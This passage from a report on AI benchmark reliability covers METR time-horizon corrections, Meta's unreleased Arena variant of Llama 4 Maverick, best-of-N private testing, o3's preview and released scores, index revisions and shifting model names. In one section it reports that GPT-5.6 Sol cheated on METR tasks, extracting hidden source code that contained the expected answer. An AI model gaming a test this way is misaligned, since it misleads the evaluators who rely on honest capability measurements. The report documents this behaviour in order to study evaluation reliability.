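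*AGI Progress Journal* relied on the curve much more heavily. It compared the uncorrected 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 with 394 for GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, calculated a doubling time of 49 days, and inferred that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in training or design. The doubling time would be 65 days if the correction lowered only the Opus 4.6 figure, and still 49 if it lowered both in proportion. The uncertainty matters more than the correction, because one of the two estimates could be anything from 5 to 66 hours, which makes the growth between them weak evidence of a breakthrough.

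### What METR's page records

METR keeps a dated log on the page with its current estimates. In the entry for 3 March, METR says it "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". The entry doesn't include the old values, and neither does OpenAI's entry on Astra's HealthBench scores, but METR gives the size of the change in a separate note. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the same winter mentions the correction in half a sentence. The log has no entry for the January re-estimates, but the page has both versions and links to the announcement, and METR has published the data and code behind them. This is well beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic provides for its own scores, and it allowed outsiders to redo the analysis.

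METR did not update all the old figures. In August the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 value, seven months after METR had raised it to more than three and a half hours. Some small changes also have no explanation. METR first published a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the January comparison lists its version 1.0 estimate as 173 minutes.

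By then the test was running out of difficult tasks. On 8 May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements "above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Cotra's predictions of 24 and 100 hours are both above that limit, so version 1.1 cannot settle them.

Cheating has since become another source of uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how testers detect and treat attempts to get around the rules. A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each choice gives a different horizon from the same results. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026)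 based its capability testing on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

On 2 September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed version 1.1 as current. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The article also says that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is roughly the post-2023 doubling time from version 1.1.

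## Llama 4 Maverick and scores earned by an unreleased version

A score can also mislead if the model that earned it is never released, even when the questions, grading and statistics are all sound. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised it with a score of 1417 on Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. A different version of Maverick, which Meta had not released, had earned that score and ranked second. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

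### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena was called LMArena at the time and Chatbot Arena before that. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote and doesn't count votes cast after the names are shown. Arena also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering.

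Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R such that the chance of A beating B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their matchups. This is the Rasch model again, with an opponent in place of a question. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. Every rating shifts slightly as new models are added.

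Voters have no answer key and may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct, but they can see at once whether it is friendly, thorough and neatly laid out, and a developer can train a model to write such answers. If a model wins 55% of votes against an otherwise equal rival because of its style alone, its rating rises by about 35 points.

Arena's "style control" tries to remove this advantage by adding features such as length and formatting to the statistical model, which then attributes some of the credit for a win to those features. It can only adjust for features that Arena measures. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes a batch of battles, started inside ordinary chats in 2026, in which voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now corrects for both biases.

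### From second place to 32nd

Meta disclosed that the tested version was experimental, but not prominently. In a launch statement that the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". He was combining the released model's price with the experimental version's score.

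The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 7 April that users had noticed Maverick performing differently on Arena than on other platforms, even with the instructions Meta recommended. With style control on, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth on Arena.

Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to test the released version and tighten its own rules.

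The released version ranked 32nd by 11 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. Some caution is needed in treating the rank as a measure of quality, because The Decoder pointed out that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

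Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on hosting companies that were still setting the models up. Some of Llama 4's early scores were too low for reasons outside Meta's control. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it accepted them, its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, and Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. Neither the denial nor the hosting problems explain the Arena result, because Meta had submitted a different model to Arena.

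In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is strong evidence of selective testing because LeCun was a senior insider, though he was about to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI work. His account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a favourable version for each test without training any version on the test questions. It may not add much to what Meta disclosed at launch unless he meant benchmarks other than Arena, and the quotations don't make clear whether he did.

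### Twenty-seven variants in private

Meta had tried many more versions on Arena than the one it advertised. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. They also counted 10 private variants from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories.

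Models sometimes name the wrong developer when asked who made them, so a count based on their answers could be somewhat off. Arena disputed many of the paper's claims but not this count. The paper's NeurIPS abstract says "one provider" tested 27 variants, without naming Meta.

A provider could withdraw a private variant at any time, and Arena published a score only if the model was released. Singh and colleagues argue that this gives companies with many variants an unfair advantage, because they can publish their luckiest result and they collect more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write, which they can use for training.

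To measure the second advantage, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures with increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in Arena's style, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, which is the 112% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. Arena objects that ArenaHard is judged by a language model rather than human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the real leaderboard, so some gain there seems likely.

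### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company has several equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and chance makes every test come out at either 1280 or 1320. If the company tests one variant and publishes the result, the published rating is 1300 on average. If it tests two and publishes the higher, it gets 1320 three times out of four, and the average is 1310. With N variants the average is

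$$1320 - \frac{40}{2^N}$$

which is nearly 1319 for five. This is the same upward bias as in Anthropic's results from its highest-scoring snapshots, and Singh and colleagues show that it arises whenever chance affects the scores at all.

The researchers also tested this on the real site. In March 2025 Cohere, the AI company where several of them work, secretly submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

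Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the results were within the expected noise. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a gap of 17 unremarkable. But this doesn't rebut the paper, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores exploits that noise. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors for a gap between two scores, and probably reflects a real difference.

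### How large the advantage is

The main dispute is over how much testing several variants raises the best score. The paper's summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but a later passage in the same version gives about 50 points for 20. Both figures can't come from one simulation, since more variants should raise the maximum further. Presumably the researchers reran the simulation after Arena criticised it and forgot to update the summary.

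Arena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen themselves, and that this width determined the result. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of the bias from luck alone. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the formula above gives a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 equally good variants should then be about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, the bias would be about 22 points.

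A gain of 50 or 100 points therefore requires variants that differ in how much voters like them. Arena considers choosing among such variants good because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winner and voters' preferences match what customers need, but Meta did not release the version it had advertised. Luck can't plausibly explain that version's lead over the released one. In Cohere's tests, neighbouring models were about four points apart, and at that spacing a lead of thirty places would be more than 100 points.

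Arena also argues that the bias fades because a released model keeps collecting new votes. If a model had 3,000 votes in testing and gets 3,000 more after release, the bias roughly halves. New votes gradually correct the leaderboard score, but a launch announcement still contains the original one.

Each side is partly right about whether the testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published a policy in March 2024 that described anonymous tests, private results and the provider's right to withdraw. The original version doesn't mention testing many variants at once. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, adds a sentence allowing this, as Arena had promised in its reply.

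Arena says any company could test as many models as capacity allowed, and that it helped Cohere test nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere submitted four between January and March, all for their experiments, but Arena's count includes image models and covers a longer period. The uneven numbers show who used private testing, but not whether Arena turned anyone away or whether smaller laboratories didn't know they could ask.

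The two sides have mostly settled one disagreement. Arena said the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8% when the real figure was 40.9%. The current version of the paper counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

### OpenAI's o3, before and after release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The released model scored much lower on two well-known benchmarks.

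| Test | Version shown in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% with 6 samples per task, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | At most 10% and just over 25%, in two settings | About 10% |

ARC Prize ran both versions on ARC-AGI-1. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI tested the released model, but OpenAI ran the December tests without Epoch AI's involvement.

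The ARC-AGI-1 question set was the same, so the fall in score must come from the model, its computation or both. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 is a different model, tuned for chat and products, and can't use as much computation as the preview. The preview had also trained on part of ARC-AGI-1, while the public model had no direct training on it. ARC Prize describes that part as 75% of the dataset, but its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says 75% of the public training set, which is a smaller and less troubling amount.

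It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to computation. The preview gained only 12 points from using 172 times as much computation, which suggests that computation can't explain the 23-point gap between the preview's lower score and the released model's score at medium effort. But the released model also gained 12 points by going from low to medium effort, which roughly doubled its cost per task on the newer ARC-AGI-2. At that rate, two more doublings would have closed the gap. A run at high effort could have tested this, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. At medium effort, it returned no answer to seven tasks, and ARC Prize marked them wrong.

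The FrontierMath question set had also changed. According to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. This change can't explain the whole difference in scores if the larger set kept the old problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, which would be 15.5% of 290 even with none of the other 110 correct. Epoch AI's 10% is about 29 correct answers, with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

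A difference in computation is the likelier explanation, because OpenAI's December results already included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later result. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the launch that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote before the release that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores for o3 and the smaller o3-mini meant. They might involve extra computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure that no customer could get that performance from the models.

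Crouse (2025) concludes in *OpenAI's o3* that readers should check version numbers. That would not have helped much in December 2024, because OpenAI used the name o3 for both the earlier version and the released one. ARC Prize now calls the earlier version o3-preview and has added a notice at the top of its original post that the released model is different.

A correction to the same post seems to have missed a figure. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the cost of the preview runs at $80 per million tokens. Three of the four rows in the post's table match that price, but the fourth still has a cost of $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, presumably left from an earlier update. At the new price, it would be $8,880.

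### What leaderboards now require

Arena said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but it had listed the experimental Maverick in second place. Its written rules are now much more specific. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, requires a model to have downloadable weights or be generally available to the public worldwide, through an API (a connection for other software) or a service such as ChatGPT. Access must last at least 30 days after launch.

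Arena lets a provider publish a score up to two weeks before a model's public release, but only if the provider publicly commits to releasing the model and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under these rules, Meta could not have put the experimental Maverick on the leaderboard without making a false statement.

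Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as "preliminary" if the model collected votes anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has enough new votes. In its reply to the paper, Arena had planned to do this only for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The final rule applies to all providers and doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

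Arena has also made some names more precise. It renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat and trinity-large to trinity-large-preview, and it lists the same image model separately when different companies host it. A change in March 2026 was less helpful, because Arena gave an older version of grok-imagine-image a dated name and made the undated name an alias for the latest version.

Arena changes its policy without marking the edits. The 30 April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let the provider of a public model choose the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message. A provider could have used the prompt to adjust tone and formatting for voters without changing the weights. The October version no longer includes the sentence that let providers choose the prompt, but it doesn't forbid them from doing so.

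Epoch AI avoids some of the confusion over o3 by labelling runs with a dated snapshot and an effort level, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 with high reasoning effort.

Arena has not adopted the first two changes that Singh and colleagues recommended, which were to publish the score of every variant, including those the provider drops, and to set a public limit on how many variants a provider may test, for example three at a time. Providers can still test as many as Arena has room for. Arena, which earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, still shares the results of unreleased models only with the companies that made them.

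## Artificial Analysis's index, where a new formula changes the ranking

On 3 September 2026, while OpenAI was still editing its own figures for GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis gave the model 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four days later, after the firm revised the index, Astra had 53 points and shared first place. By late October, after another revision, it had 57.

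The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine, which Artificial Analysis lists in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete tasks from long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business software | 5% | Yes |
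| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work through text commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
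| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid wrong guesses (5%) | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No |

Most of the scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's. The firm converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led that test in October with a rating of 1,812, which converts to 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to the model's index score.

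### How replacing one test can reverse two models

Suppose an index has nine tests, and its maintainer replaces one that counts for 10%.

| | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the eight tests that stay | 90% | 60 | 58 |
| Old ninth test | 10% | 90 | 88 |
| **Old index** | | **63.0** | **61.0** |
| New ninth test | 10% | 40 | 65 |
| **New index** | | **58.0** | **58.7** |

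Both scores fall because the new test is harder, and B overtakes A although neither model has changed. In general, replacing a test with weight w changes A's lead by

$$w \times (\text{A's lead on the new test} - \text{A's lead on the old test})$$

which here is 0.1 × (−25 − 2), or −2.7 points. When nearly every strong model gets almost full marks on a test, the old lead is close to zero, and whatever gap the new test finds goes straight into the ranking.

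### GPT-6 Astra's rank in September

Astra scored 61 points and ranked eighth among 202 comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. It was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Users objected that the result didn't match their own experience or other rankings. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure, Astra came first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162.

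The two indices could disagree without either being faulty. Lee explains in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on the ECI's mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis had dropped its last dedicated mathematics test in January.

Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index on 4 September, a day after Astra's launch. The new version adds two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and removes GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share of the index with private questions or answers doubled to 40%, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. The firm also corrected answer keys in a long-document test and stopped failing code that was correct but slow.

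Fable 5.1 came first in the new version and Astra second. The firm reported that Astra "shows a 4pt gain over GPT-5.6 Sol". The 4 points are Astra's lead over Sol, not a rise in Astra's own score. The two models had been tied the day before.

A rough calculation accounts for about three of the four points:

- The two new tests contributed about 1.1 points. Astra was about 85 rating points ahead of Sol on AA-Briefcase and five percentage points ahead on GDP.pdf.
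- A lower weight on two older agent tests contributed about 1.3. Astra trailed Sol on them by about 7 points, and their combined weight fell from 34% to 15%.
- A higher weight on AA-Omniscience contributed about 0.5, because Astra guessed wrongly much less often than Sol.

Rounding and the other changes probably explain the rest. By this estimate, more of Astra's gain came from new weights on old tests than from the new tests.

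Some users suspected that the firm had rushed out the update because Astra's result looked embarrassing. The firm said it had held back changes during recent launches and was now bringing forward parts of version 5 because models were improving so quickly. Given the timing, Astra's launch probably influenced the date. There is less reason to think the firm chose the tests to help Astra, since two Claude models led AA-Briefcase, the new test with the most weight. One user suggested updating the index on a fixed schedule, because a tester who revises a formula only after an implausible result will miss errors that produce plausible results.

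Version 4.3 followed on 7 September. It used a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Astra and Fable 5.1 were now tied at 53, with Sol at 47. Astra's lead over Sol had grown from zero to four and then six points in under a week. Artificial Analysis also changed how it passed images to models in GDP.pdf, which may be why Astra's score on that test fell from 33.2% on 4 September to 31% on 9 September.

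The firm's launch article about Astra also changed. It originally gave the score as 61, but the same address now leads to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 9 September. Readers who follow a link from a 3 September news story will find a tie for first place instead of the result the story described.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall from fourth to ninth

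Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in the second half of October, and the model entered the index in fourth place. Artificial Analysis released version 5.0 of the index on 27 October. Two days later, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Kimi had dropped to ninth. One of those five places may be due to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which entered at number one on 28 October.

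Artificial Analysis (2026) writes in its announcement of version 5.0 that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, which anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. Both figures count Kimi as open, although Moonshot did not plan to release the model's weights until 4 November. Both gaps are much larger without Kimi.

| Gap between the best model and the best open model | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
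|---|---|---|
| Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points | 12 points |
| Counting only models already available to download | 12 points | 26 points |

Even across a row, the figures are not strictly comparable.

Three new or newly revised tests account for most of Kimi's 12-point deficit. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% against 59% for the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which accounts for 3.8 index points. On HLE-Diamond, it scored 37% against 68%, which accounts for another 3.1. On FrontierCode, the best open model scored 28% against 46%, so that test probably accounts for at least 2.7 more.

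Pearl links the fall to the larger share of private questions, which would hurt a model that had trained on public ones. But the gap was widest on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public, and Kimi did better than any other open model on the private CritPt problems. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who attributes the fall to Chinese laboratories not prioritizing mathematics and science. Hsu's explanation fits the scores better, particularly as Kimi led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers general technical work. Training on public tests may still have played some part, because a new test can expose it even if the questions are public.

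### Motif and the South Korean programme

South Korea's government is running a competition to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can build on. The second round used the Intelligence Index alongside assessments by experts and users. Motif Technologies had the highest index score of the competing teams, but did worse in the expert and user assessments and was eliminated. *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026), an interview for ZDNet Korea, describes the argument that followed over whether benchmark scores reflect real ability.

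George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, denied in the interview that version 4.2 had anything to do with Motif. He said the firm had been adding private tests for some time and applied the same method to every model. The redesign can't have caused the elimination, because ZDNet Korea was already covering the dispute on 14 August, three weeks before version 4.2 was released. The index had also counted in Motif's favour.

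It is harder to rule out that the dispute influenced the redesign than the reverse. The firm knew about the complaints and had responded to them in August. But concern about training on public tests extended well beyond Korea, and Astra's launch fits the date of the update far better than the dispute does. Nothing in the interview contradicts Cameron's denial, though he has an obvious interest in making it.

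If a later round uses the index again, the organisers will need to specify in advance which version they will use. Otherwise, a revision between the deadline and the decision could reorder the teams.

### Scores that move without a new test

In some rating systems, a model's score can change even if the tester keeps the same formula and never reruns the model. For example, suppose model Z on Arena has played only against model Y and is rated 100 points above it. If Y then loses to several newcomers and drops 20 points, Z also drops 20 points.

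The ECI works similarly, with benchmarks in place of opponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the Rasch model with a separate slope for each benchmark. An old model that scored 50% on its only benchmark has a capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. If newer models do worse on the benchmark than their other results predict, the estimate of its difficulty might rise from 140 to 143, and the old model's score rises to 143 too.

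Epoch AI's choice of scale can also change scores, because it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new evidence shows that the distance between those two is 5% larger than it had seemed, GPT-5 stays at 150 and a model at 160 falls to 158.6.

These shifts occur because each new estimate uses more evidence than the last, not because of mistakes, but they can still change the order of the top models. Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points, and Globaia, which charts the ECI on a public dashboard, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points between updates. In an August snapshot from Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 161, with an interval from 158 to 169. Quoted ECI scores should therefore include the date.

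Artificial Analysis avoids this kind of movement in the Intelligence Index by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, but the frozen rating can become outdated. A drift of 100 rating points would correspond to 0.75 points on the index.

### Revising an index or freezing it

An index can't distinguish between the best models once they have mastered its tests. VentureBeat reported that the top models had reached 73 on version 3 of the index by the end of 2025, and that they scored 50 or below on version 4.0. By August 2026 Claude Opus 5 was back up to 63. Public questions also become less useful as they enter training data. If a firm never replaced its tests, its ranking would soon reflect mostly noise and memorisation.

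Artificial Analysis released four versions of its index in September 2026 alone, and even a small update can matter. In August it replaced the language models that grade three of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between first and third place in version 4.3.

The firm also doesn't retest every older model when it revises the index, which is understandable given that running Astra through version 4.1.1 cost about $3,000. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model designs, found on 2 November that only 15 of the 87 models he could match had a version 5.0 score. Globaia stopped using the index that month because it could no longer show progress since 2023.

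One way around this is to link the versions statistically. The blogger datamager compares the problem to the SAT, an American university entrance exam whose scores remain comparable from year to year although the questions change. With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a similar measure, the Progress Index, which it describes as "one scale that stays consistent over time". The firm now uses it for the long-run chart in its *AI Trends*. The Progress Index suits long-term trends better than the Intelligence Index does, but it depends on the same kind of joint estimate as the ECI, so old scores may change when the firm refits it.

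For a customer comparing this month's models, a revised index is more useful than a frozen one, provided the old results stay available. Keeping them available takes little work. Raschka's gallery displays version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores on separate cards, dates each snapshot, and marks a missing score as missing instead of filling in the old one. Artificial Analysis could do the same for the leading models at every changeover. In September it had just tested them under the old version, so publishing a table with both scores would have taken almost no extra work and would have helped users who were asking where to find the previous ranking.

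Quoting the version number with a score also helps. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, it wrote that the model ranked first on "v5.0" with 59 points. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, each a point higher than in October. The scores probably rose because the firm re-marked every model's physics answers with a more reliable grader for version 5.0.1. Google's figure is out of date, but readers can tell from the label which version it came from.

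## Model names that stay the same while the model changes

Even when a version number such as "v5.0" identifies the formula behind an index score, the model behind the name listed with the score may change. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its chat model to software developers as deepseek-chat until July 2026. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades to the model behind that name in nineteen months. Developers received each upgrade without changing their own software.

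| Date | New model behind deepseek-chat | Example of a score change in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions (IFEval): 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH): 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Chat (ArenaHard): 68.3% to 76.3% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | – |
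| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME): 39.6% to 59.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | – |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | – |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | – |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | – |

The log has before-and-after scores for only five of the ten upgrades, and for none of the last four. Where DeepSeek gives scores, the changes are often large. On ArenaHard, deepseek-chat's score rose from 41.6% to 68.3% in June 2024, and then to 76.3% in September.

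The name deepseek-chat referred to V3.1-Terminus for only a week. DeepSeek then kept that model available for comparison at a separate web address until 15 October, and the sample code in DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* still requests it as deepseek-chat. For about two weeks, the same name therefore led to two different models, depending on the address. The sample reply includes the exact version, so a tester who saved the whole reply, not just the answer, could tell which model had produced it.

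In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. According to karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, requests for it now fail, so customers notice the change. The replacement name, deepseek-v4-flash, has kept working while the model behind it changed. DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it on 31 July, then retired that model on 10 September and sent its requests to the newer V4.1 Flash.

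DeepSeek published a version name and a date for every change to deepseek-chat. Its upgrades were therefore not "silent updates", which *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines as changes to a deployed AI system that affect its behaviour and are not publicly tied to a named version and date. But anyone reading an undated deepseek-chat score would still have to guess which of the models produced it.

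### Which parts of a service can change

Customers of a hosted model depend on more than its weights. Each part listed in the table can change while the model's name stays the same. The examples come from cases described elsewhere in this report.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | deepseek-chat moved from V2.5 to V3 |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the service stores the weights | Together AI runs gpt-oss-120b in a compact format |
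| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before the user's first message | Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short |
| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers | Microsoft adds filters to OpenAI's models |
| Routing | Decides which server or model handles a request | ChatGPT divides GPT-5 requests among several models |
| Sampling | Picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities | A fault sometimes discarded Claude's likeliest choice |
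| Computation limits | Cap how much the model reasons | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort |

A company can also lower a model's precision by rounding its weights so that each takes up less memory, which is called quantization. This makes the model cheaper to run, but the rounding errors can change some answers.

Using a snapshot's exact name keeps the weights the same, but little else. Anthropic warns that it may still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says such a change is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

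Anthropic's older models still have aliases, and customers can look up the snapshot an alias currently points to with a request described in *Get a Model*. The result reliably identifies the snapshot behind a score only if the tester saves it on the day of the test, because a later lookup may return a different snapshot.

### The 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT had got worse

The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the original version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. The press took this as a collapse in ability, as in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

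All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They concluded that the model had been poor at identifying primes all along and that its habitual answer had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply afterwards.

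Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score combines 97.6% on primes with about 70% on composites, which doesn't fit a model that nearly always answers "prime".

The discrepancy probably arose because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, which excludes about 95% of composites in the range. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites but hardly any difficult ones. The model therefore lost some ability between March and June, but much less than the first headlines suggested.

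Part of that loss came from the June version giving shorter answers. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. A different prompt might have got the June version to write out its steps again, which would mean it still had the ability.

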